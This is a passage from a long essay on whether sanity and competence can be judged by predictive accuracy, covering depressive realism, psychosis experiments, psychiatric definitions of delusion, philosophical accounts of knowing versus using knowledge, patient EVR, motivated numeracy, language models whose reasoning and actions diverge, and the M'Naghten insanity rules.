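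It's hard to tell from such results whether overrating oneself does any good, because people who think they are clever will probably be pleased with themselves whether or not they are right. Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2019) distinguished high self-ratings from inflated ones by comparing people's ratings of their own intelligence with their test scores. People who thought they were clever were more satisfied with themselves and their lives, and it made little difference whether their scores supported that belief.

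### Depressive realism in later studies

*Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a forum post reviewing the research, points out that people often repeat depressive realism as settled science. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies of 7,305 people and found that depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time.

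Both groups were too optimistic on average, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and non-depressed people by 0.29. The depressed group's advantage was also larger in studies with no objective standard of accuracy (0.15) than in studies with one (0.03). Studies without such a standard can show that depressed people are more pessimistic, but not that their pessimism is accurate.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, registered their plan before collecting data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. (This Moore is Don Moore, not the Michael Moore of the meta-analysis.) They gave a version of the button task and a test of overconfidence to 246 people recruited online and 134 students. People with more depressive symptoms did not show less illusory control or less overconfidence in either group. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More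 Realistic* reports that people with more symptoms overestimated their control in one sample, and that symptoms did not predict any bias in the other.

In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*, Alloy objects that the new study repeated only the second of her four experiments, whose findings were the least robust. She also says that depressed people are more accurate only under certain conditions, and that the popular version of the idea is too broad. The first objection is fair, but with the second she gives up most of what made the idea interesting. If depressed people are more realistic only about a light bulb that comes on often and that they can't control, we can't infer much from the effect about how realistically they see their jobs or marriages.

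Positive results still appear. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* reports that when the right answer was 0, people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average, and those with more symptoms rated theirs at 1.2. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The review *Illusions of causality* says researchers have replicated the effect under many conditions. Since Moore and Fresco's average is so small, the most likely explanation is that the effect is real in some versions of the task and absent from most others.

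Results from patients support the idea less. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, patients with major depression were consistently more negative than other people, and no more likely to use the right logic for judging control. When the button did nothing, they sometimes seemed accurate, but largely because they had applied a wrong rule to poorer information and happened to get the right answer.

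### Who was wrong about the light?

The students who overestimated their control may have had good reasons. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments in which Rachel Msetfi and colleagues varied the length of the pause between trials. The original effect appeared only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. During a pause nobody can press the button and the light stays off, so a student might reasonably treat the pause as more evidence of what happens when the button isn't pressed.

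Suppose a student presses the button on 20 of 40 trials, and the light comes on 15 times with a press and 15 times without. If only the trials count, control is 15/20 − 15/20 = 0. If the pauses between trials add 40 more periods with no press and no light, the light's rate without a press falls to 15/60, and control is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A student who says that the button gives her some control is then correct about the session as a whole. The depressed students reached the experimenter's answer by leaving out the pauses.

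Another explanation is that depressed people press less often. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* examines this possibility, and *Illusions of causality* connects it with the passivity that often comes with depression. A keen student who presses on 36 trials out of 40 will see the light follow 27 of those presses, but she has only four trials in which to learn that it also comes on when she doesn't press. A student who presses half the time gets a fairer comparison, with 20 trials of each kind.

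If this explanation is right, the depressed student happens to collect better evidence for this one question but is no better at judging evidence. If the button worked, the same passivity would put her at a disadvantage, because she would turn the light on less often.

### Psychosis and the jar of beads

Psychosis seems a better place than depression to look for bad prediction, because it involves delusions or hallucinations. To test whether people with psychosis form beliefs on too little evidence, psychologists have used two jars of beads. One jar holds 85 pink beads and 15 green, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a jar out of sight and draws beads from it one at a time, putting each one back, until the participant is ready to say which jar it is.

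Many people with delusions decide after one or two beads, which psychologists call *jumping to conclusions*. Robert Dudley and colleagues (2016) combined 33 comparisons and found that people with psychosis asked for about half a standard deviation fewer beads than healthy people.

Deciding early isn't necessarily a mistake. If the first two beads are both pink, the probability that they came from the mostly pink jar is

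0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

A third pink bead would raise this probability to 0.99. Someone who is bored, or who has nothing to lose by a wrong answer, may sensibly stop at two, and a healthy person who asks for eight is more cautious than the probabilities justify. The task shows that people differ in how much evidence they want. This difference would matter more when they had a lot to lose by being wrong, as when someone decides from two odd glances that a neighbour is a spy.

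The difference may also have more to do with general ability than with delusions. Giada Tripoli and colleagues (2021) compared 817 people in their first episode of psychosis with 1,294 others. The patients were more likely to jump to conclusions, but IQ differences accounted for most of the gap.

Jumping to conclusions might explain how a delusion starts, but it doesn't explain why the delusion lasts, because someone who needs little evidence to adopt a belief might also need little to drop it. Indeed, in some early studies with beads, patients with delusions changed their estimates more than healthy people did when a bead of the other colour appeared. But in a 2006 study, Todd Woodward and colleagues gave patients with schizophrenia short stories one sentence at a time, and the patients were slower than other people to give up a first interpretation that later sentences had made unlikely.

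### The hollow mask and the odd syllogism

If you look from a short distance into the hollow back of a mask, you will probably see a face that sticks out towards you. Danai Dima and colleagues (2009) showed pictures of hollow and normal faces to 13 patients with schizophrenia and 16 healthy people. The healthy participants nearly always saw the hollow faces as sticking out, but the patients usually saw that they were hollow.

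The patients judged the masks more accurately, but this doesn't mean they are better at prediction in general. Almost every face people meet sticks out. Suppose that only 1 face in 10,000 is hollow, and that a hollow face is 100 times more likely than a normal one to produce the image that reaches the eye. The chance that this face is hollow is still only about 1%, so the better guess is that it sticks out. In a laboratory where half of the faces are hollow, the better guess is that it's hollow. Whether the patients or the healthy people predict better therefore depends on what share of the faces the experimenter makes hollow.

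Researchers often explain the result as people with schizophrenia relying less on expectations and more on their senses. Hallucinations seem to need the opposite explanation. Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett (2017) repeatedly paired a checkerboard pattern with a faint tone, until some people reported hearing the tone when only the pattern appeared. People who heard voices in daily life reported these phantom tones more often, whether they were patients with psychosis or healthy people, some of whom considered themselves psychic. Evidently, people can mistakenly hear what they expect without being ill.

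In *Are people with schizophrenia more logical than healthy volunteers?* (2007), Gareth Owen, John Cutting and Anthony David compared how the two groups reasoned. A logically valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. For example, if all harbour pilots can breathe underwater and Smith is a harbour pilot, then Smith can breathe underwater. On problems in which logic and common sense conflicted, the patients did better than the volunteers. Owen and colleagues suggested that common sense had interfered with the volunteers' reasoning.

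That result hasn't held up well. Rasmus Revsbech and colleagues (2015) gave 29 such arguments to 38 patients with schizophrenia and 38 healthy people. The healthy group did better on every type, most clearly on valid arguments with strange content. After the researchers adjusted for intelligence and performance on other mental tests, neither group did significantly better.

None of these tasks has shown a general failure of prediction that distinguishes people with psychosis from healthy people. Some of the differences are real, but the groups overlap so much that a healthy person can easily do worse than a patient, and a psychiatrist could not diagnose schizophrenia from someone's performance on the beads task.

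### How psychiatrists define a delusion

Psychiatrists diagnose delusions by looking at a particular belief and how the person holds it. In the United States they mostly use the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual. The fifth edition (2013) describes delusions as fixed beliefs that are "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The fourth edition called them false beliefs based on incorrect inference, and the fifth still calls them false in its glossary. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, defines a delusion as a belief that is demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, and that contrary evidence changes only briefly, if at all.

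The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had already given a reason to leave falsity out of the definition of delusion. A man may be certain that his wife is unfaithful because of the way the cutlery lay on the table. If she is in fact having an affair, his belief is true, but he still has a delusion of jealousy because he would have believed it whatever she did. An examiner who checked only whether the belief was correct would miss the delusion.

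Clinicians can also mistake a true belief for a delusion. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, the wife of a former US attorney general, told reporters that people around President Nixon were involved in crimes and had held her against her will. Many people dismissed her as disturbed or drunk, until the Watergate scandal showed that much of what she said was true. The psychologist Brendan Maher called this kind of mistake the "Martha Mitchell effect". A psychiatrist can rarely investigate a patient's story personally, so "resistance to evidence" may in practice mean resistance to the psychiatrist's opinion.

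The manuals also make an exception for beliefs that are ordinary in a person's culture or religion. Without it, a psychiatrist who did not believe in spirits would have to diagnose everyone in a congregation that did. But a belief does not become more accurate because many people share it. Suppose two fishermen are equally certain, on no evidence, that a drowned captain causes the storms. One learned this in his village, where everybody believes it, and the other made it up. Their weather forecasts will be equally bad, but a doctor is likely to be concerned only about the second man.

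The exception makes sense if the doctor is looking for signs that something has gone wrong in a particular mind. The first man learned his belief in the usual way, from people he had reason to trust, while something more unusual must explain the second man's. Rapoport had hoped to test sanity against experience so universal that nobody could reasonably reject it. Psychiatrists instead compare a person with the people around them, which doesn't measure how accurate the person's beliefs are.

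It is also possible to have a delusion and be right about nearly everything else, like the skilled pilot who is certain that his neighbours poison his tea. Psychiatrists have a diagnosis for people like him, *delusional disorder*, in which the person may function quite normally apart from the delusion and its consequences. His record with ships shows that he is a competent pilot. It doesn't help a psychiatrist decide about the tea. (Whether he is answerable for attacking a neighbour is a separate question, for a court.)

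### Delusions that people don't act on

Many patients with delusions do not act on them. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the word "schizophrenia", described patients who believed they were emperors or popes but still did humble chores around the hospital. Others said the staff were poisoning them but ate what the staff served. He compared this to double bookkeeping, in which the patient keeps the delusion and ordinary reality in separate accounts.

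People with the Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some become frightened or violent, as one might expect, but others go on living with the supposed impostor and never search for the missing person.

Simon Wessely and colleagues (1993) studied 83 patients who had recently entered hospital with delusions. About 60% said they had acted on a delusion at least once, usually without violence.

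Some philosophers conclude that patients who don't act on their delusions don't really believe them. Gregory Currie has suggested that these patients imagine something and mistake it for a belief. On Ramsey's account, a chicken's belief that caterpillars are poisonous consists in its avoiding them. If that is right, it is unclear what a patient believes about his soup when he says it is poisoned but eats it willingly. Lisa Bortolotti replies that most people fail to act on some of their beliefs. A smoker can sincerely believe that cigarettes are killing him and light another, and a patient may be too tired, frightened or demoralised to act on a delusion.

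Sanity is hard to grade by prediction in these patients, because their words and choices can imply different forecasts. The man who eats the soup may say he'll be dead after lunch, but if you ask him to plan the afternoon, he may arrange a game of cards. An examiner who scores his statements will find him a terrible forecaster. One who infers his forecasts from his choices, as Richens and colleagues did with their agents, will find him a normal one, because his choices show that he also has the right information.

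### Accuracy, or change when predictions fail?

Accuracy at one moment is a poor measure of sanity. People can be wrong because of bad teachers or bad luck, as sane people in the Middle Ages were about the planets. They can also be right for bad reasons, like Jaspers's jealous husband, whose delusion that his wife was unfaithful happened to be true. How people respond to evidence against their beliefs is a better test, because it allows for what they have had the chance to learn. Jahoda and Kelly both paid more attention to this response than to accuracy, and the diagnostic manuals' definitions of delusion have the same emphasis.

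It is hard to say how much someone's beliefs should change, though. Suppose the pilot is 99% sure that his tea is poisoned and sends it to a laboratory, and that a clean result is 20 times more likely if the tea is harmless. One clean result cuts his odds from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, so he should still be 83% sure. That is the right response given where he started, although an observer might take it for stubbornness. Two more clean results should bring him down to about 1%.

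If he suspects that the neighbours have bribed the laboratory, a clean result is about as likely whether or not his belief is true, so it needn't change his mind. He can protect any belief like this by adding others, and so can a scientist. Le Verrier twice protected Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, once to explain the orbit of Uranus, where he was right, and once to explain the orbit of Mercury, where he was wrong. His reasoning was the same both times, but by Kelly's definition he might have had a disorder in the second case, if a single persistent discrepancy counts as consistent invalidation. Walker and Winter, who are sympathetic to Kelly, also find his formal definition problematic in several respects (*Psychological disorder and reconstruction*, 2005).

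People can also make sure that their predictions don't fail. Kelly described *constriction*, in which someone narrows their world until little in it surprises them. Someone who is afraid of crowds may stop leaving the flat, which then serves much the same purpose as the dark room. Kelly also used *hostility* in a special sense, to mean trying to force the evidence to fit a prediction about other people that has already failed. A man who expects his friends to abandon him may test their loyalty so cruelly that they do. Because his prediction has come true, he has no failed prediction to make him revise his beliefs, but he has driven his friends away.

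Causation may also run the other way. Don Bannister, a British psychologist who worked with Kelly's theory, suggested in the 1960s that some people develop disordered thinking because events have repeatedly refuted their expectations. When he and colleagues tried to reverse this by making patients' expectations come true, their verdict was "not proven". If he was right even in some cases, a person may stop making firm predictions because they have always failed, and too much change would then be part of the cause.

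To measure how people revise beliefs about themselves, Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate their chance of suffering misfortunes such as cancer, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. In 2014, Christoph Korn and colleagues found no such bias in patients with depression. By this measure, depressed people would again seem more realistic.

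An experimenter can mistake good news for bad. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that the average risk of a disease is 30% and that his own is 20%. He learns that the average is 25%. The experimenter records this as bad news because it is higher than the man's estimate of his own risk. But the disease is rarer than he thought, so he sensibly lowers that estimate to about 17%, and the experimenter concludes that he has ignored a warning. Jason Burton and colleagues argued in 2022 that such effects can produce the pattern without any optimism, and reported finding it for neutral events, which people have no reason to hope for or fear. FORRT's *Optimism where there is none*, an entry in a record of replications, lists a 2023 attempt by Neil Garrett and Sharot that did not find the pattern for neutral events.

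*Depression and judgment of control* (1990) tested whether 96 students could correct themselves in the button task, where the right answer is known. After the first task, the students were given feedback and were paid for accurate judgements. The mildly depressed students improved and the others did not. If willingness to learn from error measured sanity, the mildly depressed students would be saner, a conclusion clinicians would probably reject.

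Some people have a disorder even though their beliefs are accurate and respond normally to evidence. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may know that the stove is off. She checks it, finds that it is off, and correctly predicts that it will be off the next time she looks, but ten minutes later she checks it again.

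## What separates having predictive ability from using it?

A woman who keeps going back to check a stove she knows is off has the information she needs but doesn't act on it. People with no disorder have such lapses too. A ship's pilot may run aground because he was tired or in a hurry, even though he could easily have foreseen it, and an examiner who saw only the wreck might wrongly conclude that he couldn't read a tide table.

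### The aviary and the drunk

Plato discussed the difference in the *Theaetetus* (English translation on Perseus). Socrates says that a man who has bought a cloak but isn't wearing it possesses it without having it. He then compares knowledge to birds in an aviary. We catch a bird when we learn something, and have to catch it again inside the aviary whenever we want to use what we learned. A man who knows both 11 and 12 can therefore mistake one for the other by catching the wrong bird.

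Socrates then objects to his own comparison, because it seems absurd that a man could go wrong because of knowledge he is holding in his hand. Theaetetus suggests that pieces of ignorance may be flying among the pieces of knowledge, but then the man needs a way to tell them apart. If he does this with further knowledge, he has to keep that knowledge in a second aviary, where the same problem arises.

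Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguished three senses of "knower". Any human being is a knower of grammar in the sense of being able to learn it. Someone who has learned it is a knower in a second sense, because they can use it at will if nothing external prevents them. Someone who is now recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. The same distinction applies to a child who could become a harbour pilot, a trained pilot at home, and a pilot guiding a ship. The child needs years of instruction to gain the ability, while the pilot at home only has to go to work to use it.

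Obstacles can also be internal. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how people can do what they know they shouldn't. He thinks it would be extraordinary for someone to act against knowledge he is using, but not against knowledge he has and isn't using. A man may know that dry food is good for people, and which foods are dry, without registering that the food in front of him is one of them. Similarly, a pilot may know that deep-draft ships must wait for high water but not think of the ship he is on as one.

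Strong desire or anger can also put people in the condition of someone asleep, mad or drunk. They may still say all the right things, but Aristotle thinks this proves nothing, since a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and a beginner can string together the phrases of a subject he doesn't yet understand.

Aristotle's account fits lapses of attention better than it fits a smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking clearly about lung disease. Donald Davidson argued in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) that a person can judge one action to be better, all things considered, and still freely do another. On Aristotle's account, the smoker has the knowledge but isn't using it when he lights up, while on Davidson's he has it in mind and acts against it. It's hard to see what observation would decide between the two accounts, because both lead us to expect that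 the smoker will say he shouldn't smoke and then smoke.

### Ryle, Chomsky and Sosa

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treats knowledge and skill as dispositions, like brittleness. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Ryle also distinguishes capacities from tendencies. A pilot may be able to speak French without ever doing so, but one who tends to swear will sometimes swear.

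Ryle's answer to the problem of the second aviary was that knowing when to apply what one knows is part of the skill, and shows in how the person acts. He reached it while arguing against a different target, the assumption of many philosophers that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then apply it. He objected that one can choose a stupid rule to consult, so choosing well would require another rule, and so on forever. On this view, a pilot who can recite every rule about tides but never thinks of them on the bridge would be missing part of a pilot's skill.

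In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and the use of it *performance*. Competence in this sense is close to an internal model and doesn't mean reliable success. Most people can't follow the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit ran away" at normal speed, but with a pencil they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat ran away. Chomsky would say that their knowledge of English covers the sentence, but their memory is too limited to follow it at normal speed.

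This separation lets linguists study grammar without worrying about coughs and distractions, but it also makes claims about competence hard to refute, since a linguist can blame any failure on performance. In the early 1970s, the anthropologist Dell Hymes objected that competence defined this way leaves out too much. A child who could produce every grammatical sentence of English but didn't know when to say them would seem unable to talk properly. Hymes proposed the term "communicative competence" to include knowing when to use what one knows.

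*Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* sets out the three parts of what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls a complete competence: the innermost skill (the "seat"), the agent's overall condition (the "shape"), and the situation. A harbour pilot has the seat if he has learned the channel and how ships handle. He keeps it when he is asleep or drunk, but he is then in bad shape. If he is sober and rested but fog hides the shore lights, the situation is wrong. He has the complete competence to bring the ship in only when all three are right.

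It is awkward that the pilot gains and loses complete competence as the fog comes and goes, though he himself hasn't changed. This is harmless as long as people say which part of competence they mean. A licensing board wants to know about the seat, and a captain who needs a pilot tonight wants to know about all three parts. But none of the three obviously covers a pilot who is skilled, alert and in clear weather, and doesn't bother to use his skill.

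### Cashiers on a good day and an ordinary one

Work psychologists have measured how much effort affects performance. Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli (1988) compared *maximum performance*, what people can do when they try their hardest, with *typical performance*, what they do from day to day. They measured supermarket cashiers' maximum speed by timing them on a standard set of groceries, and their typical speed from checkout scanner records. They held that a test measures maximum performance if people know they are being assessed, accept that they should do their best, and have to sustain the effort only for a short time.

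Cashiers' speed on the test was only weakly related to their speed on ordinary days, with a correlation of 0.14 among new hires and 0.32 among experienced cashiers. If both speeds follow the usual bell curve, the faster of two new cashiers on the test would also be the faster on ordinary days about 54% of the time. Among experienced cashiers, the figure would be about 60%. A manager who cared only about ordinary speed would therefore do little better than chance by hiring on the test alone.

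Some of the mismatch must come from things other than effort, such as customers who chat or can't find their money. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, examined effort more directly by giving 138 people an Internet-search task under both conditions. People put in significantly more effort under the maximum condition. Differences in motivation then explained less of the difference in their results, and differences in skill explained more, as one would expect when everyone is trying hard.

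When researchers later pooled studies of this kind, the average correlation was about 0.4 after correction for measurement error, so the cashiers were a somewhat extreme case. Even so, someone's best performance is a rough guide to their ordinary performance at most. (Whether a person who did badly could have done better is a question for testers, and needs methods of its own.)

### Patient EVR

Lack of effort doesn't explain the case of EVR, a patient Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was an accountant, married with children and respected by his colleagues and his church. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour and also had to remove much of the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. Afterwards his intelligence was still well above average, and he did well on the standard tests for frontal damage.

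He put his savings into a business with a partner his family had warned him about, and went bankrupt. Employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him after 17 years, and he soon remarried against his relatives' advice. That marriage also failed. He could take two hours to get ready for work. To choose a restaurant, he might compare the seating plans, menus and management of several, drive to each to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide. He kept dead houseplants, broken television sets and bags of empty juice cans.

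In a 1991 paper, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR still understood what would happen in social situations. They gave him problems and asked him to list possible solutions, describe the likely consequences and work out steps towards a goal. In one problem, a bank teller hands over too much money, and the person tested has to say what might happen next. EVR did as well as healthy people or better. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio calls him "Elliot" and reports that, after producing a long list of options, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

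EVR was tested on problems about invented people, and somebody else had already identified those problems. Nobody scored his forecasts about his own affairs, so we don't know what probability he gave to bankruptcy when he signed the agreement with his partner. He could have judged other people's prospects well and his own poorly, so his case doesn't prove, as is often thought, that a person can have foresight and fail to act on it.

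Damasio's explanation is that EVR's feelings no longer guided his choices. He thinks that in most people, remembering a past disaster brings back some of the bodily alarm that went with it, which quickly rules out bad options. In 1990, Damasio and colleagues showed disturbing pictures to EVR and others with similar damage. Their skin hardly reacted when they only looked at the pictures, but it did react when they had to describe them.

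Antoine Bechara and colleagues then invented a gambling task with four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card and bring only $250 in losses per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the second pair, while patients with damage like EVR's kept choosing from the first. In a 1997 follow-up, three of six patients could explain which decks were bad and still chose from them.

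Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a simpler explanation in 2005. In the original task, the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players learn to prefer them and then have to reverse that preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that losses appeared early, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. Their trouble with the original task may therefore come from difficulty reversing a preference, with no special role for bodily alarm.

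Another possibility is that EVR could answer questions but couldn't set them for himself. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) sent three other patients with frontal injuries to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few rules. The patients had to decide for themselves what to work on next and when to stop. All had good test scores, but they worked inefficiently and broke rules they had understood.

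Damasio's theory fits the evenings EVR spent choosing a restaurant, since without feelings nothing would end the comparison. The explanation based on the errands fits the mornings he spent getting dressed. Fellows and Farah's explanation might account for his staying in the failing business, if its early promise kept him there. A single patient with a large injury can't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

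### The gun-control table

People may also fail to use their skill with numbers when they dislike the answer. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (circulated in 2013). Some participants saw these invented results for a skin cream and had to say whether it helped.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
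| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream made things worse, since only 75% of the people who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128). At a glance it seems to work, because 223 is the largest number. As one would expect, people who had scored well on a numeracy test were more likely to get this right.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. This time, politics affected their answers. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it suited the other side. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, doing the division only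 when the first-glance answer didn't suit them.

They also argued that this could be sensible, because one person's opinion on guns has almost no effect on the law but a large effect on whether their friends still like them. Another possible explanation is that people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones on any subject, and partisans on each side find different results surprising.

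The finding became well known before anyone had firmly established it. In 2017, Kahan and Ellen Peters reported a successful replication, but Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported a failed one. In a preregistered replication, Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that numeracy increased the political bias. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numeracy and the bias in a large sample chosen to represent the US population.

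These disputes are mostly about whether numerate people are more biased than others, and it no longer looks as though they are. There is better evidence that people of all abilities do worse on this problem when the right answer is unwelcome, which is itself an example of people not using an ability they have.

### Language models that work out one choice and make another

Researchers can ask a language model to write out its reasoning before it acts, then compare the reasoning with the action. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model from Google. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a set of coloured buttons. Each button had a different average reward, which the model could discover only by pressing it.

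A standard method for this problem is to score each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then press the button with the highest score. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. Suppose green has given an average reward of 0.5 over eight presses and red gave 0.3 on its only press. Green's score is 0.5 + 0.74 = 1.24 and red's is 0.3 + 2.10 = 2.40, so the agent presses red to learn more about it.

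Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it picked the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button with the highest score only 21% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method. The model could evidently choose between buttons it had tried, but it often failed to press an untried one when its own calculation gave that button the highest score.

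Trial-and-error training on the rewards made smaller versions of Gemma2 explore more, though still too little. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, worked out the right button in only 13.7% of steps and pressed it in 41.6% of those. Random guessing would have given 33%, so its reasoning had little influence on its choices. A version trained further on an unrelated paper-reading task worked out the right button in 16.5% of steps and pressed it in 50.3% of those. For models of this size, working out the right button was a bigger problem than acting on the answer.

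Part of the gap may arise because language models are bad at acting randomly, as *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes. A model may correctly identify the best policy as pressing red 70% of the time and blue 30%, but be unable to produce that mixture. But this can't explain Gemma2's choices, because the method it had written out names a single button.

Sometimes an agent that seems not to use an ability actually lacks it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written traces, but a stronger stated wish to explore didn't correlate with more unusual or more novel choices. The two did correlate when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty. The models had been trying to explore but couldn't tell which options were unexplored, which the paper calls an "intention-ability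 gap".

Later work has shifted from what models write to what they can report or encode about their situation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, fetch a key and open a door. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall although it reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, inferred its preferred positions from its moves, and measured how much value each move lost. Letting the model reason before moving cut this loss from 0.47 to 0.27. However, the size of the gap between belief and action is uncertain because the estimate of the model's preferences was weak. It predicted 29% of the moves the model made before reasoning, while guessing among four directions would predict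 25%.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 18 systems on 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. Each system was asked what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the systems choose from a list in one pass, without written reasoning. The six most accurate systems had answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action. The 85% was for GPT-6.1, a reasoning model that chose well 88% of the time.

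Those percentages understate how useful knowledge was. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of situations, so most of its errors were bound to occur in them. It chose wrongly in about 10% of those situations, compared with about 30% of the rest. Li and colleagues also warn that their questions may not have covered every fact that mattered.

To deal with this, they built situations in which the answers to the factual questions determine the correct action. Some models answered every factual question correctly and chose perfectly when given a bare list of the facts, but did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when asked to go straight from the full record to an action. A short program that combined each model's own factual answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time. Unlike Aristotle's man with the dry food, who overlooks a fact about what is in front of him, these models could report every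 fact they needed but didn't put the facts together when they had to choose.

In the more realistic situations, giving the models the facts helped most of them very little. In the simulated household, one model improved by 16 points when the researchers told it what to aim for next, but by no more than 5 points when they gave it any set of facts. Shallice and Burgess's patients had similar trouble on the shopping street, though there is no evidence of a common cause.

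### When is it incompetence not to use an ability?

Suppose a pilot who knows the harbour well takes a ship across the bar at low water and runs aground. He may not have noticed how deep the ship sat, or he may have noticed and not cared because it wasn't his ship. He may have meant to wait for the tide but given in to hunger. He may have been awake for twenty hours, or he may have done it on purpose for a share of the insurance. He knows the tides equally well in every case, but different things would have saved the ship. A reminder would have been enough if he hadn't noticed how deep the ship sat, but useless if he wanted the insurance money.

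EVR doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. He could describe consequences when asked, he seems to have wanted a job and a marriage, and he was more inclined to deliberate for hours than to act on a whim. Aristotle recognised people who don't keep to their decisions and people who don't deliberate at all, but EVR often deliberated at length without deciding. The models that had all the facts but didn't combine them resemble him more than they resemble a careless pilot.

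Whether these failures count as incompetence depends on the task. The pilot who didn't notice the ship's depth would pass a written test on tides, and deserve to. But noticing the depth is part of a pilot's job, so missing it on the bridge is a failure of competence. The job also requires staying alert for a normal shift, but not for twenty hours. If he is exhausted, the judgment depends on whether he could have refused the ship.

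In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa says that an archer in a competition has to shoot when his turn comes, and can't wait until he is less tired or the light improves. Most pilots are freer to wait. A pilot who can't tell when he is too tired to work, or when the fog is too thick, lacks a skill that matters as much as steering.

The pilot who wrecks the ship for money isn't incompetent, because he did what he set out to do. The shipowner's serious complaint is about the pilot's aims. The pilot who doesn't care is harder to classify. He is competent if competence means succeeding when one tries, but not if it means succeeding reliably on ordinary days, which is the definition a shipowner would probably prefer.

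A pilot who gives in to impulse once can still be competent. If he does it regularly, he can't carry out his own plans, which is a failure of control even by his own standards. Aristotle compared such a person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them. A forecaster with the same weakness could still get an excellent Brier score if he only had to publish probabilities.

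## How do courts test sanity and competence?

A pilot who regularly gives in to impulse may foresee a wreck and cause it anyway. A shipowner can stop hiring him, but a criminal court has to decide whether he deserves punishment. Lawyers usually ask whether the accused understood what he was doing and, separately, whether he could have stopped himself. They have disagreed since the 1840s about whether lacking self-control should count as a defense.

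### The M'Naghten rules

In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the British prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, apparently mistaking him for Peel. The jury found M'Naghten not guilty on the ground of insanity, and the House of Lords then asked the judges to state the law. In *M'Naghten's Case*, the judges answered that jurors should presume the accused sane unless the defence clearly proves that, because of a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind", he didn't know the nature and quality of his act or didn't know that it was wrong.

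For example, a deckhand who throws a sleeping sailor overboard, believing the man is a sack of ballast, doesn't know the nature of his act. Another deckhand might know that it is a sailor but be too ill to realise that drowning him is wrong.

The judges also considered people who have a particular delusion but are otherwise sane, like the pilot who is certain that his neighbours poison his tea. They said that a court should judge such a person by what the law would allow if the delusion were true. If the pilot kills a neighbour who he thinks is about to force poison down his throat, he goes free, because he would be acting in self-defence if he were right. If, under the same delusion, he kills the neighbour in revenge for poisoning his tea last year, he is punishable, because revenge would be a crime even if the neighbour were guilty.

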